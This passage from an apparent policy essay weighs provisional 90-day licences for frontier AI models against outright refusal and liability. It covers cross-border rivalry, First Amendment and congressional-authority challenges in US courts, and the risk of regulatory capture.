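A country that licenses its own developers may lose both the market and the evidence to developers elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a bad model can spread across borders.

A licence can apply to every company that sells in the country, wherever it is based. American drug law works this way, and foreign companies accept this because the market is so large. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that strict rules sometimes spread. European drug regulation used to be looser than American, but it moved towards the American approach.

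Rivalry is also a reason to prefer a provisional licence to a refusal. A company that can sell to 10,000 customers while it finishes its studies loses less ground than one that can't sell at all. But domestic licensing can't stop people from downloading a foreign model, or a foreign government from using one.

### Courts and capture

American companies would probably challenge a licence in court. The AI Now Institute expects some of them to rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Developers decide what a model learns from and which questions it refuses, and judges may see this as similar to a social media company choosing which posts to show. Courts might also strike down rules that force companies to disclose these decisions. A licence would be easier to defend if it regulated what a model does, such as breaking into a computer, rather than what it writes. A ban on publishing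 a model's weights would be harder to defend, because a developer could argue that publishing them is speech.

The agency would also need clear authority from Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission and the FDA both created provisional approval through their own regulations, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's version. An agency that did the same for AI today would have a much weaker legal case. Since 2022 the Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. So Congress would have to write the expiry date and the power to suspend into the law. This would make them harder to challenge in court, but also harder to change if 90 days proved to be the wrong length.

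The industry could also come to control its regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work in 2022. It also notes that Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. AI adds another conflict of interest, because evaluators may have to rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products.

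Large companies can also afford regulation better than small ones. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen the leading firms, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. They also suggest guarding against regulatory capture by making officials wait before taking industry jobs and moving them regularly between roles.

A 90-day licence could make regulatory capture worse, because officials and companies would be negotiating all the time, and officials who had approved a model might not want to admit a mistake. Having different staff decide on renewal would help. The licence could also give the government too much power over companies. A company that needs the government's permission four times a year would find it hard to refuse the government anything, and the Defense Department had already punished Anthropic for refusing to let the department use its models for surveillance.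 Published standards and a right of appeal would each give partial protection against both problems.

### Refusal, liability or a provisional licence

Some people would conclude that a regulator should refuse every frontier model until its developer has shown that it is safe. Their best argument is that some harm can't be undone. If a model could cause a catastrophe in its first month, a licence that expires in the third would expire too late. Carpenter and Ezell, who mostly favour learning from experience, admit that the worst AI risks could leave the world in a condition that is hard to escape, which may call for stricter rules from the start.

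If the regulator refused only the release, though, the company would still have the model and could use it internally. To avoid that danger, the regulator would have to stop the training too. It would also have to say what evidence would end the ban, which nobody can do at present.

Others would drop licensing and rely on lawsuits and disclosure. The AI Now Institute quotes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". With liability, companies don't have to wait for permission, and officials can't favour the ones they like. Companies have to pay for the harm they cause, and if they also have to publish their test results, customers and researchers can judge the risks for themselves. Carpenter and Ezell accept that these critics may be right, but note that approval usually exists alongside liability.

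This approach seems good enough for most AI products, but it works less well for the most capable models. A victim has to prove that a particular model caused the harm, which can be difficult when an attacker has used several. The largest companies may treat fines as an ordinary business expense, and none could pay for a large enough disaster.

A provisional licence makes most sense for a hosted model whose likely failures are serious but limited, such as breaking into a supplier's network. A small release would reveal some of these failures, and the company could stop the service before many people were hurt. A licence makes much less sense for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the first failure could cause one. But the same model may pose both kinds of risk. A regulator could license it for programming and block its use in biology, but would then be relying on the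 company's safeguards to enforce the block.
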